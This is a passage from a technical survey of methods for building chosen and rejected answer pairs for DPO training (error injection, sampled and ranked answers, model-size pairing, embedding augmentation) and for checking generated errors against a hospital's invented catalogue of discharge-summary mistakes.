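Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, used error injection on clinical text while building MediPhi, a 3.8-billion-parameter model based on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini. They had used GPT-4o to write 2.5 million synthetic examples, each with an instruction, an input such as a nursing note or a radiology report, and an output. They selected 130,852 of the best examples and used each output as a chosen answer. To get each rejected answer, they gave GPT-4o one randomly drawn error type and asked for a response only marginally worse than the original.

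Five of the twelve error types affected the substance of an answer: wrong facts, faulty logic, misreadings, oversimplified reasoning and answers that were only partly right. The other seven mostly affected its form: vague wording, too many words, too few words, uneven detail, poor style, bad grammar and misspellings. Corbeil and colleagues do not describe checking whether the edits succeeded.

They measured the result on twelve clinical datasets and averaged the scores:

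| Stage | Starting from Phi-3.5 mini | Starting from MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| After DPO on the injected errors | 42.2 | 43.4 |

The DPO stage added 0.4 points in one case and nothing in the other. The full project improved on Phi-3.5 mini by 6.9 points, nearly all of it from earlier stages.

The error types are one likely reason. Corbeil and colleagues used a general list of ways an answer can be bad rather than a list of errors their model made. The seven types that concern form may have taught the model little, because a model that already writes fluent English has little to learn from a misspelled rejected answer. The chosen answers also came from the same collection as the SFT examples, so the model may already have learned most of what they could teach. Some edits may have failed, and the twelve datasets may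 not detect the faults that DPO corrected. No experiment separates these explanations, but the result shows that more than 100,000 injected errors can have almost no measurable effect.

### SaFeR-ToolKit: training a second model to make mistakes

Asking a large model to edit every answer is expensive, and the errors it adds may differ from those the model in training makes. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a large model only for a first batch. The goal was to make vision-language models, which take images and text as input, better at deciding when to help and when to refuse. Before each reply, the vision-language model writes a trace of named reasoning steps, called "virtual tools", such as checking what the image shows or predicting possible harm.

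They made the rejected answers in two stages. First, Gemini 3.0 Pro edited 3,000 good traces and replies, adding an error drawn at random from five types:

- leaving out a necessary step;
- choosing an unsuitable step;
- doing something other than what the step's name promises;
- inventing facts about the image;
- contradicting an earlier step.

Xu, He and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on these 3,000 flawed answers, which they used for nothing else. This second model received only the original prompt, not the good answer, and wrote a new flawed answer. This produced 18,654 preference pairs.

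The DPO stage brought clear gains. The scores below are the percentages of answers to which GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, gave the highest possible mark, averaged over five safety tests:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B after SFT | 65.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| 3B after SFT and DPO | 70.8 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| 7B after SFT | 73.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 |
| 7B after SFT and DPO | 77.0 | 73.2 | 77.9 |

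These figures look far better than MediPhi's, but the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Here the five error types describe faults in the same traces that the judge was grading. Xu, He and colleagues also do not report a comparison with DPO on the 3,000 seed pairs alone, so it is unclear how much the second model contributed.

The drawbacks of writing rejected answers from scratch are that they are no longer close copies of the chosen ones, nobody has picked their error types, and no step confirms that they are worse. Authorship also differs in every pair, as in the study by Savage and colleagues, because Gemini wrote the chosen answers and a small Qwen model wrote the rejected ones.

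The hospital could adapt the idea by fine-tuning a small model to turn its clinicians' corrected sentences back into the faulty originals. The model would learn from real errors and still make small edits to a known text. But the team has only 200 errors, and just 14 of them are wrong negations.

### Checking the edits

In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give unusually full figures for the checking step. They worked on translating mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean and still mean the wrong thing, for example if it covers all numbers where the original statement concerns only some. They used SFT, not preference pairs, to train a model to diagnose such errors, but their method of making and checking errors would work equally well for rejected answers.

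They began with 17,825 correct translations and a list of 28 error types, which they had developed by reading about 2,000 faulty ones. For each correct translation, Claude Sonnet 4 decided which types could apply and wrote one faulty version for each. Two filters followed:

| Stage | Faulty translations | Share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 makes the edit | 70,832 | 100% |
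| Lean accepts the result as valid code | 56,673 | 80.0% |
| A second pass confirms a clear error type | 52,521 | 74.1% |

The Lean filter removes broken code, so the remaining translations are wrong only in meaning. Without it, a model could recognise many faulty translations by their syntax. Most of the 20% that failed did so because of differences between versions of Lean rather than bad edits.

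In the second pass, Claude Sonnet 4 compared each edited translation with the original and assigned an error type from scratch. This removed another 4,152 items. The same model made the errors and checked them, so any misunderstanding it had could survive both stages.

Wang and colleagues asked experts to judge samples from each stage. The experts approved 78.3% of 240 initial edits and rejected the rest because they had the wrong type of error or failed in some other way. They approved 86.2% of 240 results from the second pass. In a separate inspection of 200 items, 98% had the correct label. These checks measured slightly different things, and a cautious team would plan with the lower figures.

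If an edit meant to add an error leaves the answer correct, DPO trains the model to avoid a good answer. Labelling an error with the wrong type does less harm, because the loss does not use the label and only the planned proportions of error types are distorted.

Wang and colleagues also compared Claude's edits with those of a program that applied six simple rules, such as changing a constant or replacing an equality with its opposite. Only 57.9% of the program's edits were valid Lean. A model trained on them to detect faulty translations found 5.3% of the faults in the test set, while a model trained on Claude's edits found 83.6%. This comparison favours Claude's edits, because Claude also made the errors in the test set. On a separate collection of naturally occurring errors, training on Claude's edits improved the detection score (F1) only from 0.565 to 0.596.

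The hospital has no equivalent of Lean, but a program can confirm the simplest edits, such as a dose in the rejected summary that appears nowhere in the notes. For the rest, a judge can compare both summaries with the notes, and clinicians can read a random sample. Each pair takes a clinician less than the 20 minutes per comparison that Jeong and colleagues recorded, because the clinician knows where the edit is. If 5 of 100 sampled pairs are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate in the whole set is about 2% to 11%.

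### Why near-identical pairs are precise but unstable

Small edits make clear what the model should learn. To see why, split both answers into a shared beginning a, a middle that differs (m⁺ in the chosen answer and m⁻ in the rejected one), and a shared ending b. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. The log-probability ratio r is then a sum:

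r(y⁺) = r(a) + r(m⁺ | a) + r(b | a, m⁺)

r(y⁻) = r(a) + r(m⁻ | a) + r(b | a, m⁻)

The DPO margin is β times the difference between these two lines. The term r(a) is the same in both and cancels:

margin = β × [ r(m⁺ | a) − r(m⁻ | a) ] + β × [ r(b | a, m⁺) − r(b | a, m⁻) ]

If the first 200 words of two summaries are identical, those words cancel out and cannot affect the margin. Two answers written independently usually differ from the first sentence, so almost nothing cancels out.

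In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this algebra to computer programs. They sampled 20 solutions to one problem from a 7B model and found that the solutions differed mainly at a few critical places. When the model continued from a correct version of such a place, 90.0% of its programs worked, compared with 3.2% when it continued from a faulty version. Their training method therefore gives the middle twice the usual weight and leaves the ending out of the rejected answer's score. The same terms cancel, although their pairs come from sampled programs rather than injected errors.

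The words after the error are the same in both answers, but they do not cancel because they follow different text. Suppose the chosen summary contains "5 mg once daily" and the rejected one "50 mg once daily", and the model gives "once" a probability of 0.90 after the right dose and 0.60 after the wrong one. The two contexts are almost identical, so an update that lowers the probability of "once" in the rejected answer will usually lower it in the chosen answer too. This is one way training can make the chosen answer less probable.

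Now suppose training subtracts 1 from the raw score that the model converts into the probability of "once", in both contexts. The probability falls from 0.90 to 0.77 after the right dose, and from 0.60 to 0.36 after the wrong one. The log-ratios are −0.16 and −0.52, so their difference grows by 0.36. This lowers the DPO loss, even though both texts have become less probable. Raising the score by 1 would have made both texts more probable and increased the loss. The fall for each word is small, but over a long ending the falls can add up to more than the chosen answer gained at the dose itself.

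When both answers lose probability, other texts must gain it, and the pair contains no information about whether those texts are better or worse than the chosen answer.

Xu, Yu and colleagues added the SFT part to the RISE loss for this reason. They cite *Smaug* (2024), where Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues warned that DPO can fail when the two answers are very similar. Removing the SFT part lowered RISE's scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, but the edited texts were single steps with short endings, and half of Qwen2's pairs were ordinary full solutions. DPO may be more likely to fail on a long summary with a one-word edit near the top.

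The remedy has a drawback for the hospital: the extra term is ordinary SFT on the chosen text, so it also makes any unsupported fact in that text more probable. A simpler precaution is to record r(y⁺), which DPO already computes, throughout training. A steady fall below zero is a warning.

Another way to make pairs with small differences is to improve the model's answers instead of adding errors to good ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a stronger model revise the trained model's answer just enough to improve it, then used the revision as the chosen answer. The hospital's 300 corrected drafts have the same form, with clinicians as the revisers. Revision keeps the model's real mistakes in the rejected answer, but it requires a draft that contains a mistake and a reviser able to find it, while error injection requires only a good answer.

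### A missing penicillin allergy

The hospital team wants a pair for its most common error type, omission. It picks a corrected summary and asks the generator to leave out one clinically important fact. These extracts are invented:

| Text | Extract |
|---|---|
| Notes (prompt) | Admitted with pneumonia. Penicillin allergy: widespread rash in 2019. Doxycycline for five days. Repeat X-ray in six weeks. |
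| Chosen summary | Treated for pneumonia with five days of doxycycline. Allergic to penicillin (rash). Follow-up X-ray in six weeks. |
| Rejected summary | Treated for pneumonia with five days of doxycycline. Follow-up X-ray in six weeks. |

The edit passes the checks. The allergy is in the notes, so leaving it out is a real omission. The rest of the rejected summary doesn't mention it, and nothing else has changed. If the generator had written "No known allergies" instead, the summary would also have been wrong, and arguably more dangerous, but the error would have been a wrong negation, so the team would have had to move the pair to that error type or discard it.

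The edit removes 4 of the 17 words in this extract, or 24%, so a distance filter with RISE's 5% threshold would reject it. In a full summary of 400 words, the same edit changes only 1%. The team should therefore measure distance over the whole summary and allow a larger distance for omissions than for wrong numbers. An omission also makes the rejected summary shorter, and if this happens in every such pair, the model may just learn to write longer summaries.

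The sentence about doxycycline is the same in both summaries, so it cancels in the DPO margin. The summaries differ from the next word, which is "Allergic" in the chosen one and "Follow-up" in the rejected one. Suppose that after training the log-ratio is −2 for the chosen summary and −9 for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.7 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, even though the model now assigns the correct summary only about a seventh of its original probability. Some of the lost probability may have gone to a third version, with the line "No known allergies".

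## Making pairs by sampling and ranking model answers

Error injection needs a good answer to start from and produces only the errors that somebody requested. Alternatively, a developer can let models answer the prompts normally and then label which answer is better. The mistakes are then natural, but the labels aren't known in advance. The developer can get them by scoring the model's own answers, assuming that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's, telling the generator which answer should be worse, or reusing the labels of existing pairs.

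### Ranking the model's own answers

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Have the model in training write several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score every answer with a test, a reward model or a judge.
4. Mark a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected, and skip prompts where all the answers score about the same.
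5. Train with DPO and, if there is money for it, repeat with the improved model.

This suits the hospital because it has far more patients' notes than corrected summaries. In the invented catalogue, 300 drafts contain 200 errors, or 0.67 per draft. If errors occurred independently, 51% of drafts would have none, and five drafts for one patient would include at least one clean and one faulty draft 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since the model may make errors in all five drafts when the notes are confusing. The team would still have plenty of material, but telling the clean drafts from the faulty ones would be difficult.

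Where a test exists, it is the best way to rank answers, but it can still miss errors. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, sorted solutions to mathematics problems by their final answers, a test that a solution can pass despite a wrong step. To see whether this matters, they added misleading steps to solutions that still ended correctly. A model fine-tuned on these altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the solutions.

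Reward models make more mistakes. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models on 92,534 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had compared. On new pairs, three of these models agreed with people's choices 71%, 75% and 80% of the time. Judges may be no better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about 65% of the time. People also disagree with one another, so not every mismatch is a model error.

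Pairing answers with very different scores reduces the number of wrong labels. If an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance, the ranker would prefer the worse of two random answers to the same prompt 25% of the time. Given the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers, it would be wrong only about 8% of the time. This works only if the noise is random. Sampling more answers won't correct a ranker that always overlooks omissions.

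### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest comparison between pairs sampled from a model and pairs from existing datasets. The team had Llama 2 7B write 16 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Training on these pairs worked better than training on the same number of pairs from the original datasets, whose answers came from people or other models. This held even when the reward model had learned from those same original pairs, so better labels probably don't explain the gain. Pairing the best answer with a random one worked much worse, and on one of two tests it left the model worse than before. The team got its best results by keeping every pair whose score gap passed a threshold, but this also gave them more data, since 16 answers can form 120 pairs.

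Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, made a similar comparison with Mistral 7B and 60,000 pairs based on UltraFeedback. They changed the ranker first and the answers second. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to its own:

| Who wrote the answers | Ranker | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
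| Other models | GPT-4 | 16.5% | 20.4% | 1,664 |
| Other models | PairRM, a small ranking model | 16.4% | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| The model itself | PairRM | 25.2% | 23.7% | 2,198 |

Changing the ranker made almost no difference, while changing the writer raised the win rate by 8.8 points. The new writer also made the trained model's answers 35% longer, and the gain adjusted for length is only 2.9 points, which is the safer figure to quote. More rounds of sampling and training improved the scores further and made the answers even longer.

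The model's own answers are also harder to rank because they resemble one another. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 when Mistral wrote both, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback.

Setlur and colleagues found that a model's own answers also help in SFT. Fine-tuning a 7B model on its own correct solutions worked about as well as fine-tuning it on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to twice as many problems. Part of the gain came from having several solutions per problem, but the model's own solutions kept an advantage of more than one percentage point when each problem had only one. They think these solutions are easier to learn because the model already assigns them fairly high probability.

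In their DPO experiments, pairing correct solutions with the model's own wrong ones did not improve on SFT. DPO did better than SFT once they cut each rejected solution off at its mistake. To find the mistake in each of eight wrong solutions per problem, they had the model continue from every step several times and chose the step from which it was least likely to recover. Training on these shortened pairs did as well as SFT on eight times as much data. Whole-solution pairs don't always fail, since ordinary DPO on right and wrong solutions helped Qwen2-7B in the RISE experiments. But a model seems to learn more from a natural mistake when the pair also shows where it is.

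These experiments all date from 2024 and used models that are now old. A more recent one, by Geng and colleagues, also favours own-model answers, though only slightly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its average score over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same chosen answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

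### Which answer to reject

When each prompt has hundreds of answers, pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring is a poor choice. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200 answers to each prompt. The researchers took the answers at seven points of the score distribution (the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean) and trained on each of the 21 possible pairings.

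The best rejected answer was usually the one scoring two standard deviations below the mean. When Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to prefer an answer two standard deviations above the mean to this one, its length-adjusted win rate was 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the conventional pairing of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Narrowing the gap by using a rejected answer one standard deviation above the mean reduced the win rate to 34.6%. The conventional pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 answers fail in ways that the model rarely repeats.

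For smaller budgets, they recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random answers and choosing the highest-scoring of all the answers available. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but the match is loose. On a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. In practice, the advice is to reject a poor answer but not the worst one in a huge sample. With only five drafts per patient, the hospital can pair the best with the worst.

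The hospital should measure how often its judge is right before generating thousands of pairs. Clinicians could compare 100 pairs of sampled drafts without seeing the judge's choices. This would take about 33 hours at the 20 minutes per comparison that Jeong and colleagues recorded. Testing the judge on the 300 corrected drafts would take less work, but the test would be easier to pass because a judge could pick the corrected draft by the clinician's wording without detecting the corrected fact.

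### Pairing a larger model with a smaller one

A team without a trustworthy judge can rank answers by model size. Two models from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer becomes the chosen one. Geng and colleagues showed that this can work even when neither model is better than the one being trained. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality (the delta) between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

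They tested it on Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Its original preference data contain answers by models of up to 72 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8B starting model but replaced the answers and labels. The scores are averages over 11 tests:

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score of the 8B model after DPO |
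|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The 3B answers did as well as the expensive data, and even the 1.5B model's answers improved a model that had outscored it by 11 points. SFT on weak answers instead makes the stronger model worse. The team filtered UltraFeedback to leave only answers by models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B's average was 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs.

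Labels based on size agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time. No comparable rate is available for human preferences. The disagreements did little harm, since training on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the student (the model in training) and both teachers (the models that write the answers) are directions in a space with many dimensions. The cosine α between each direction and the ideal one measures how good that model is. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. It helps if

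(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × h > 0

Here α₀ is the student's value, α₁ the better teacher's and α₂ the worse teacher's. The overlap h measures how much the training step also reinforces the student's own errors. Suppose α₀ is 0.8, α₁ is 0.6 and α₂ is 0.4, so both teachers are worse than the student. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, and training helps as long as h is below 0.09. If the three models' errors are unrelated and there are 1,000 dimensions, h will typically be within about 0.02 of zero, so the condition nearly always holds.

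The argument depends on the errors being unrelated, but models that learned from similar text probably share many errors. When the student wrote the chosen answers itself, the formula shows that training helps only if the weaker model makes the student's mistakes in a stronger form. A smaller model from the same family may do so, which would fit the small gain of 0.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

A difference in size between two models isn't always enough to make their answers a useful pair. The team tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. Results improved until the average score gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the 8B student worse. Both answers lost probability during training, and since both were better than the student's own, the student may have been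 learning to avoid good answers.

For the hospital, the method is cheap, private if the models run on its own computers, and imprecise. Summaries by a 3B and a 1B model will differ in fluency, length and layout as well as accuracy, and DPO can strengthen any consistent difference, even one in the number of bold headings. The smaller model may also make mistakes that the hospital's model never does. All the main results come from broad tests with very large sets of prompts. Curci and colleagues have since explored the limits of the hypothesis.

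### What the difference between two answers teaches

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how the correctness of each answer in a pair affects training. They had Nemotron-4B write several solutions to each of 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained separate versions of Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs, listed here with the preferred answer first: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Before this training, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on mathematics tests. Afterwards, all four versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect was best, but even the version trained to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones improved.

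Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The same model wrote both solutions in each pair, so when both are correct there is no obvious reason for the chosen one to have better reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO on mathematical text, whatever the labels. A run with random labels would help to test this, but they don't report one. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reversing the labels did make the model worse.

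Their second experiment tested how many pairs are necessary. They began with 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B wrote the chosen solution and the much smaller s1-3B wrote the rejected one. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated each solution on five qualities, such as whether every step follows from the one before and whether the arithmetic is right. They then trained on only the pairs with the largest difference in one quality. The top 1,000 pairs raised scores on hard problems by up to 2.3 points, and the top 5,000 came within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. Selecting pairs by how well the steps followed from one another worked most consistently.

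These figures are encouraging for small projects, but the 1,000 pairs were the most distinct of 16,500. The team still had to generate all 16,500 and have the judge rate each solution five times. Selecting pairs saves on training, which is rarely the expensive part of a small project. It could also save expert time if the hospital used a judge to choose which pairs clinicians check.

When the rejected solutions came from s1-3B, taking the chosen ones from increasingly large models barely changed the results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and programming, which the training problems did not cover.

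### Asking for a better or a worse answer

A generator can also write each answer to order. RLCD, a method from 2023, uses two contrasting prompts, for example one that asks for a helpful answer and one that asks for an unhelpful answer. The prompt decides the label. RMBoost, the method that Shen, Xu and colleagues developed a year later, lets the generator see the first answer while it writes the second:

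1. The model answers the prompt normally.
2. A program decides whether the second answer should be better or worse.
3. The model rewrites the first answer accordingly, guided by a list of qualities such as completeness, relevance and accuracy.
4. Optionally, a judge compares the two answers, and the program discards pairs that fail the check.

Neither method guarantees that the label is right, because a model asked for a better summary may add an unsupported fact. Shen, Xu and colleagues argue that a model follows an instruction to improve or damage a text more reliably than it weighs several qualities at once, but they do not report how often the labels are wrong. In return for better labels, the method accepts less natural answers. Their measure of how unnatural they are is a weight:

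w = P(y₂ | x, y₁, label, instruction) / P(y₂ | x)

The numerator is the probability that the generator writes the second answer y₂ on request, given the prompt x and the first answer y₁. The denominator is the probability that it would have written y₂ without the request. If w is close to 1, the generator might have written the requested answer anyway. The median w was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD.

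To compare the methods, they trained reward models and measured how often these agreed with existing preference labels. For Gemini Nano 1, a small model, the percentages were:

| Source of the synthetic pairs | Reddit summaries, synthetic only | Reddit summaries, real and synthetic | Question answering, synthetic only | Question answering, real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge compares two ordinary answers | 68.8 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 61.3 |
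| RLCD | 70.7 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| RMBoost | 71.5 | 77.3 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

With real pairs alone, the same model reached 74.6% on summaries and 63.7% on question answering. Synthetic pairs were therefore a poor substitute for real ones, but adding them to real pairs helped if their labels were good enough. Adding the judge-labelled pairs lowered both scores. RMBoost's lead over RLCD was small on summaries, and RLCD was slightly ahead when Gemini Nano 2 was trained only on synthetic pairs.

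The list of qualities was essential. When the team replaced it with a plain request for a good or bad answer, the question-answering score fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with the real pairs alone. Leaving out the final check lowered the score by only 0.6 points. In another version, they skipped the first step, used an existing good answer as the chosen one and had the model write a worse one. This improved results on two of the three datasets they tested. This method is effectively error injection, with a looser instruction and no limit on how much text may change.

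The hospital could use RMBoost in this last form, with its catalogue in place of the list of qualities. It should not expect the same gains, because the experiments had 92,534 real pairs for summarisation and 14,982 for question answering, and they tested reward models, not models trained with DPO.

### Multiplying pairs without writing text

Some methods start from the labelled pairs a project already has. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, propose one called LENS that produces no text at all. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. LENS creates slightly altered copies of these lists:

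1. Llama 3.1 8B reads each prompt and answer and outputs an embedding.
2. A small network learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and to restore it. Its training also pushes chosen and rejected answers apart.
3. A program adds random noise to the 16 numbers and restores the result, which gives a new embedding near the old one.
4. The new embeddings keep the labels of the old ones, and a small reward model trains on both.

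The inherited label can be wrong if the noise carries a chosen answer past a rejected one. Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

gap between the copies ≥ gap between the originals − O(s√d) − O(e)

The gap is the difference in score under the best possible reward model of this kind, and s is the amount of noise. The number of compressed values is d (here 16), and e is the error in restoring an embedding. O(…) means "at most a constant times". Labels are therefore reliable for pairs with a clear difference and doubtful for close ones. Neither the proof nor the main experiments give a rate of wrong labels.

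In the test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and a much stronger reward model scored the picks. With 1,000 real pairs from a dialogue dataset, the average score was 1.43. Expanding the data eightfold with LENS raised it to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best method that generated text. LENS took 24 minutes in total, while the text-based method took 5.2 hours. With only 100 real pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. The compression step was necessary, because adding noise directly to the embeddings brought almost no improvement.

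LENS produces embeddings rather than text, so it cannot supply pairs for DPO, and clinicians cannot read its output to check it. Every copy also lies close to a real answer, so LENS is unlikely to add error types that the real pairs lack. It is better suited to training a ranker. The hospital could expand its 300 pairs with LENS, train a small reward model on them, and use that to rank the drafts its own model writes. Tao and colleagues tried something similar with SFT, using their reward model to select the training answers. In 61% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on answers selected by a text-based reward model.

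*LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) instead gets new pairs from a model's failures to reproduce expert answers. The model writes wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, and each option should follow from a particular student error. For example, a student who is asked for 130% of 40 but takes 13% by mistake would answer 5.2, but a fine-tuned model wrote 12. The data consist of 1,434 questions, each with three wrong options and teachers' explanations of the errors behind them. After SFT, the model writes several options for each error. Those that match the teacher's option exactly count as chosen and the rest as rejected. Training alternates between SFT and DPO, and the model writes new options after each pass through the data.

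Exact matching works well for numbers but badly for the related task of explaining an error, because it counts a correct explanation in different words as a mistake. Parikh and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They tried GPT-4o-mini as a more tolerant matcher, but the results were worse.

| Training | Wrong options that match the teacher's | Error explanations judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|
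| SFT only | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| DPO on pairs made from the teachers' own options and explanations | 51.4% | 57.0% |
| LookAlike | 51.6% | 57.2% |

The middle row matters most for a small project because its pairs required no generation and worked equally well. They use the teacher's option for one error as the chosen answer and the teacher's options for the question's other errors as the rejected ones. Alternating between SFT and DPO contributed more than the source of the pairs. Without alternation or another stabilising method, LookAlike scored only 49.3% on explanations.

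No two discharge summaries match word for word, so the hospital can't apply the test to whole drafts, but it could apply the test to single facts. A program could extract the dose of each drug from five drafts and compare it with the dose in the clinician's corrected version. This would label wrong doses fairly reliably, but it would work only for patients whose summaries clinicians have already corrected.

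### Natural errors, but less control over their type

Sampling gives the hospital the errors its model really makes, in roughly their actual proportions. Sampling again after SFT updates these errors to match the fine-tuned model, whereas an old catalogue would be out of date. The difference between sampled and deliberately generated errors is greatest for omissions. A generator prompted to leave out an important fact will pick one that looks important, such as a penicillin allergy, while the hospital's model may tend to omit facts buried in the middle of a long nursing note.

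Sampling takes many drafts to collect enough examples of a rare error. Suppose the team wants 500 rejected summaries for each of two error types. In the invented catalogue, at most 80 of 300 drafts contain an omission and at most 14 contain a wrong negation. At those rates, if errors occur independently, five drafts for one patient will include an omission about 79% of the time and a wrong negation about 21% of the time. The team would need notes from about 630 patients for the omissions and 2,350 for the wrong negations. It would then have to find the wrong negations among nearly 12,000 drafts, using a judge that may miss them. Error injection would need about 500 good summaries for either type, plus a few to replace failed edits.

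Sampled pairs also isolate the error less clearly. Two drafts for the same patient share little wording, so little cancels out in the DPO margin, and the better draft may contain a different error. The hospital could use sampled drafts for omissions and injection for wrong negations. It would still need a judge that can recognise important omissions in the sampled drafts, and even clinicians find it hard to agree on which omissions are important.

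## Measuring whether the generated errors match the real ones

Before training on generated pairs, the hospital team should compare the errors in them with the catalogue, whether those errors come from injection or sampling. The team should check whether every type of real error also occurs among the generated ones, whether the types occur in similar proportions, and whether the errors arise in the same contexts, such as the same kinds of notes and the same places in a summary. A generator can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

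Suppose the team gives its first generator a set of corrected summaries and asks it to add one realistic error to each, without naming a type. Two clinicians then label 200 of the results using the catalogue's definitions. They should label what the generator actually wrote, even when the request named a type, because generators sometimes make a different error from the one requested. Ideally, they would see real and generated errors mixed together, without knowing which are which. All the figures in this table are invented:

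| Error type | Real errors | Generated errors | Real share ÷ generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 40% | 5% | 8.00 |
| Wrong number | 20% | 35% | 0.57 |
| Wrong timing | 15% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Unsupported addition | 15% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Wrong negation | 7% | 15% | 0.47 |
| Other | 3% | 0% | – |

### Coverage by type and by exact error

Type coverage is the share of real errors whose type also appears among the generated ones. Here it is 97%, because only the "other" errors are missing. High coverage is easy to achieve, because a single omission among 3,000 generated pairs would be enough to count every real omission as covered.

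Exact-match coverage is much stricter. For each real error, the team gives the generator the same notes and the corrected summary, samples many altered versions, and checks whether any contthe same mistake, such as 50 mg of the same drug instead of 5 mg. As with the error types in the catalogue, the chance of seeing a particular error at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is now the probability that the generator writes it in a given sample. If q is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for 100 samples and over 99.9% for 10,000. A coverage figure therefore means little without the number of samples. Even a high figure may include errors that the generator almost never makes, so reporting q is more informative. Exact matching works best for numbers, dates and negations. For omissions, the team can check whether the generator left out the same fact.

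### Comparing the proportions

Frequency match describes how closely the proportions of error types agree. A simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of real errors that belong to type i, gᵢ is the share of generated errors that do, and Σ adds up the differences over all types. D is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets have no type in common. For the hospital,

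D = ½ × (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.03) = 0.43

43% of the generated errors would have to change type for the proportions to match. Some distance is unavoidable in small samples. Two random samples of 200 errors from the hospital's own model would differ by about 0.08 on average.

The distance also depends on how the team defines its types. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) compared faults they had injected into database pipelines with real incidents. The distance was 1.0 when they sorted the faults by cause and 0.67 when they sorted them by symptom. They had only 10 real incidents, so both figures are rough.

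A chi-squared test estimates whether a difference could be due to chance. It compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both sets had the same proportions:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The hospital has 80 real omissions and 10 generated ones. If the proportions were the same, each sample of 200 would have about 45, so omissions contribute 35²/45 for each sample, or 54.4 for both. Adding the other types gives a total of 92.4. With six types, chance alone would produce a value above 11.1 only 5% of the time, so the mismatch is clearly not due to chance.

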